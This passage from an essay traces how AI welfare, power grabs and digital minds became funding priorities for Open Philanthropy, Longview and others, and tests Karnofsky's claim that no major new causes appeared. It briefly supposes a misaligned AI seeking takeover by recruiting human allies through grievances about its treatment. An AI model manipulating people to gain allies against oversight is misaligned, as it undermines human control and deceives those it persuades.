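Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving provide little evidence of influence. None of the six areas in their governance request is named for power grabs, and Coefficient Giving's letter about 2025 doesn't mention them as a priority. The organisation may still have directed money to the problem, since grants through other donors may not appear in public records.

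### AI welfare

Open Philanthropy had been interested in questions about which beings matter morally since at least 2017, when Muehlhauser included them in his list for scholars. Finnveden devoted a quarter of his series to digital minds. His favourite project was to take existing ideas about what AI companies could do for their models and add enough detail to make the ideas easy to carry out. Bowman put AI welfare on his checklist eight months later.

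However, Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, announced in 2024 that it would leave several smaller areas, which made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving, and wouldn't expand into new causes by default. It decided not to fund research on whether digital minds could matter morally, which Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in exploring. A staff member at Rethink Priorities estimated in *Has your organisation lost funding* that the change had cost the organisation significant funding for work on digital sentience, but called the estimate speculative.

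When Good Ventures stopped supporting work on digital minds, it said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. A funder can therefore leave out a subject for reasons unrelated to its importance, such as the leaders' limited time or their reluctance to answer for every grant. Good Ventures has since become open to supporting work on digital minds again.

In May 2025 *Digital sentience funding opportunities* announced fellowships and project grants from other funders: Longview, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. The organiser had thought for years that people were overlooking the area, and gave two signs that this was changing. Anthropic had devoted 22 of the 123 pages in its report on the Claude 4 models to whether the models might matter morally, and more scientists considered sentient AI a real possibility in the near term. The organiser didn't mention a list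 of neglected projects.

Longview Philanthropy repeated the offer in 2026. Its *Request for Proposals* covers the possible consciousness, moral status and legal position of AI systems, and how society might respond. According to *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, much of the request was the same as the year before, but the technical research it described was somewhat more specific.

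By July 2025 Anthropic had one person working full time on the welfare of its models and was trying to hire another. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the subject had become very practical. For example, researchers can ask a model about its preferences in several ways and see whether the answers agree. They can also offer it options, such as some computing power to use as it chooses, and see what it does.

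Better models made it possible to check whether a model's answers about what it prefers are consistent, since this requires a system that can hold a conversation. But the answers remain hard to interpret, because training can make a model say almost anything. Some people think that training a model to report that it is content might make it content, while others think this would only hide a problem. Karnofsky suggested that developers at least keep one version that they haven't trained to describe its experiences in any particular way.

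He doubted that anyone would ever know much more about whether AI is conscious, but he expected people to start caring anyway once they had worked alongside AI systems or made friends with them. He also gave a reason for treating AI decently that comes from the older problem of misaligned AI. A system trying to take over could win human allies by pointing out how badly people had treated it, and treating it well would remove that argument.

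The lists raised this subject early, but no one can show that they brought in the money. The largest funder moved away from the subject a few months after Finnveden's series. Later funders cited Anthropic's published work and scientists' opinions. Bowman's checklist might have encouraged Anthropic to do that work, or it might have described what the company already planned.

### Karnofsky's claim that nothing major was new

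In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, Karnofsky wrote that, as far as he could tell, no new cause that looked highly competitive with the most popular ones had appeared among people concerned with the long-term future "in over a decade". People had identified all the main ideas very early. *Astronomical Waste*, an essay on how much value an existential catastrophe would destroy, dates from 2003, eight years before the effective altruism movement had a name. The people who found those ideas were still looking, so he thought the easy discoveries were probably over.

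His claim was about the years before 2022, so later events can't refute it. But he also expected new discoveries to be harder, and the three cases are a test of that.

All three cases support him in that none introduced a subject the field had never considered. Muehlhauser had asked about moral status in 2017, the commenter's reading on what follows alignment went back to 2012, and Karnofsky's own list touched on the governance of a transformed world, digital minds and dangerous imbalances of power. Finnveden said that few of his ideas were original.

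His 2022 list had no separate question about power grabs, and the priority they later received counts against him. Within four years, 80,000 Hours ranked the problem second in the world and Longview was offering up to $2 million a year for a single project. A cause can therefore become a high priority long after someone first thinks of it, once people work out how the harm would happen and what might prevent it. For a funder, this later work matters as much as the original idea, because nobody can give a grant until there is a project to fund.

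Karnofsky could reply that all three subjects belong to the cause he already favoured, making the best of the most important century. Whether they count as new causes depends on how finely causes are divided. They add nothing to a list with a single entry for transformative AI, but add at least two entries to a list that counts coups and digital minds separately. Work on pandemics raises the same problem. In 2024 more than 30 scientists warned about mirror bacteria, artificial organisms built from mirror images of life's molecules, and Berger called the risks unprecedented. For a biosecurity funder, mirror bacteria were an important new danger within an existing cause.

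He also had an argument that didn't depend on the history. He thought a good approach to almost any problem someone might discover would be to avoid a world run by misaligned AI and use transformative AI to build a wiser civilisation, which could then solve the problem. He compared this to a person in mortal danger, who should escape first and reconsider their goals afterwards.

That argument requires people to avoid misaligned AI and also to end up with a wiser civilisation, and alignment provides only the first. If a small group uses obedient AI to take permanent control, the wiser civilisation doesn't follow. Forethought argues that people can't always leave such challenges to future AI, since some decisions will be hard to reverse by the time it is able to help. Karnofsky himself sounded closer to this view in 2025. He told 80,000 Hours that one question people should ask about AI was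 whether it would be too loyal to us and "put psychopaths in charge of the universe".
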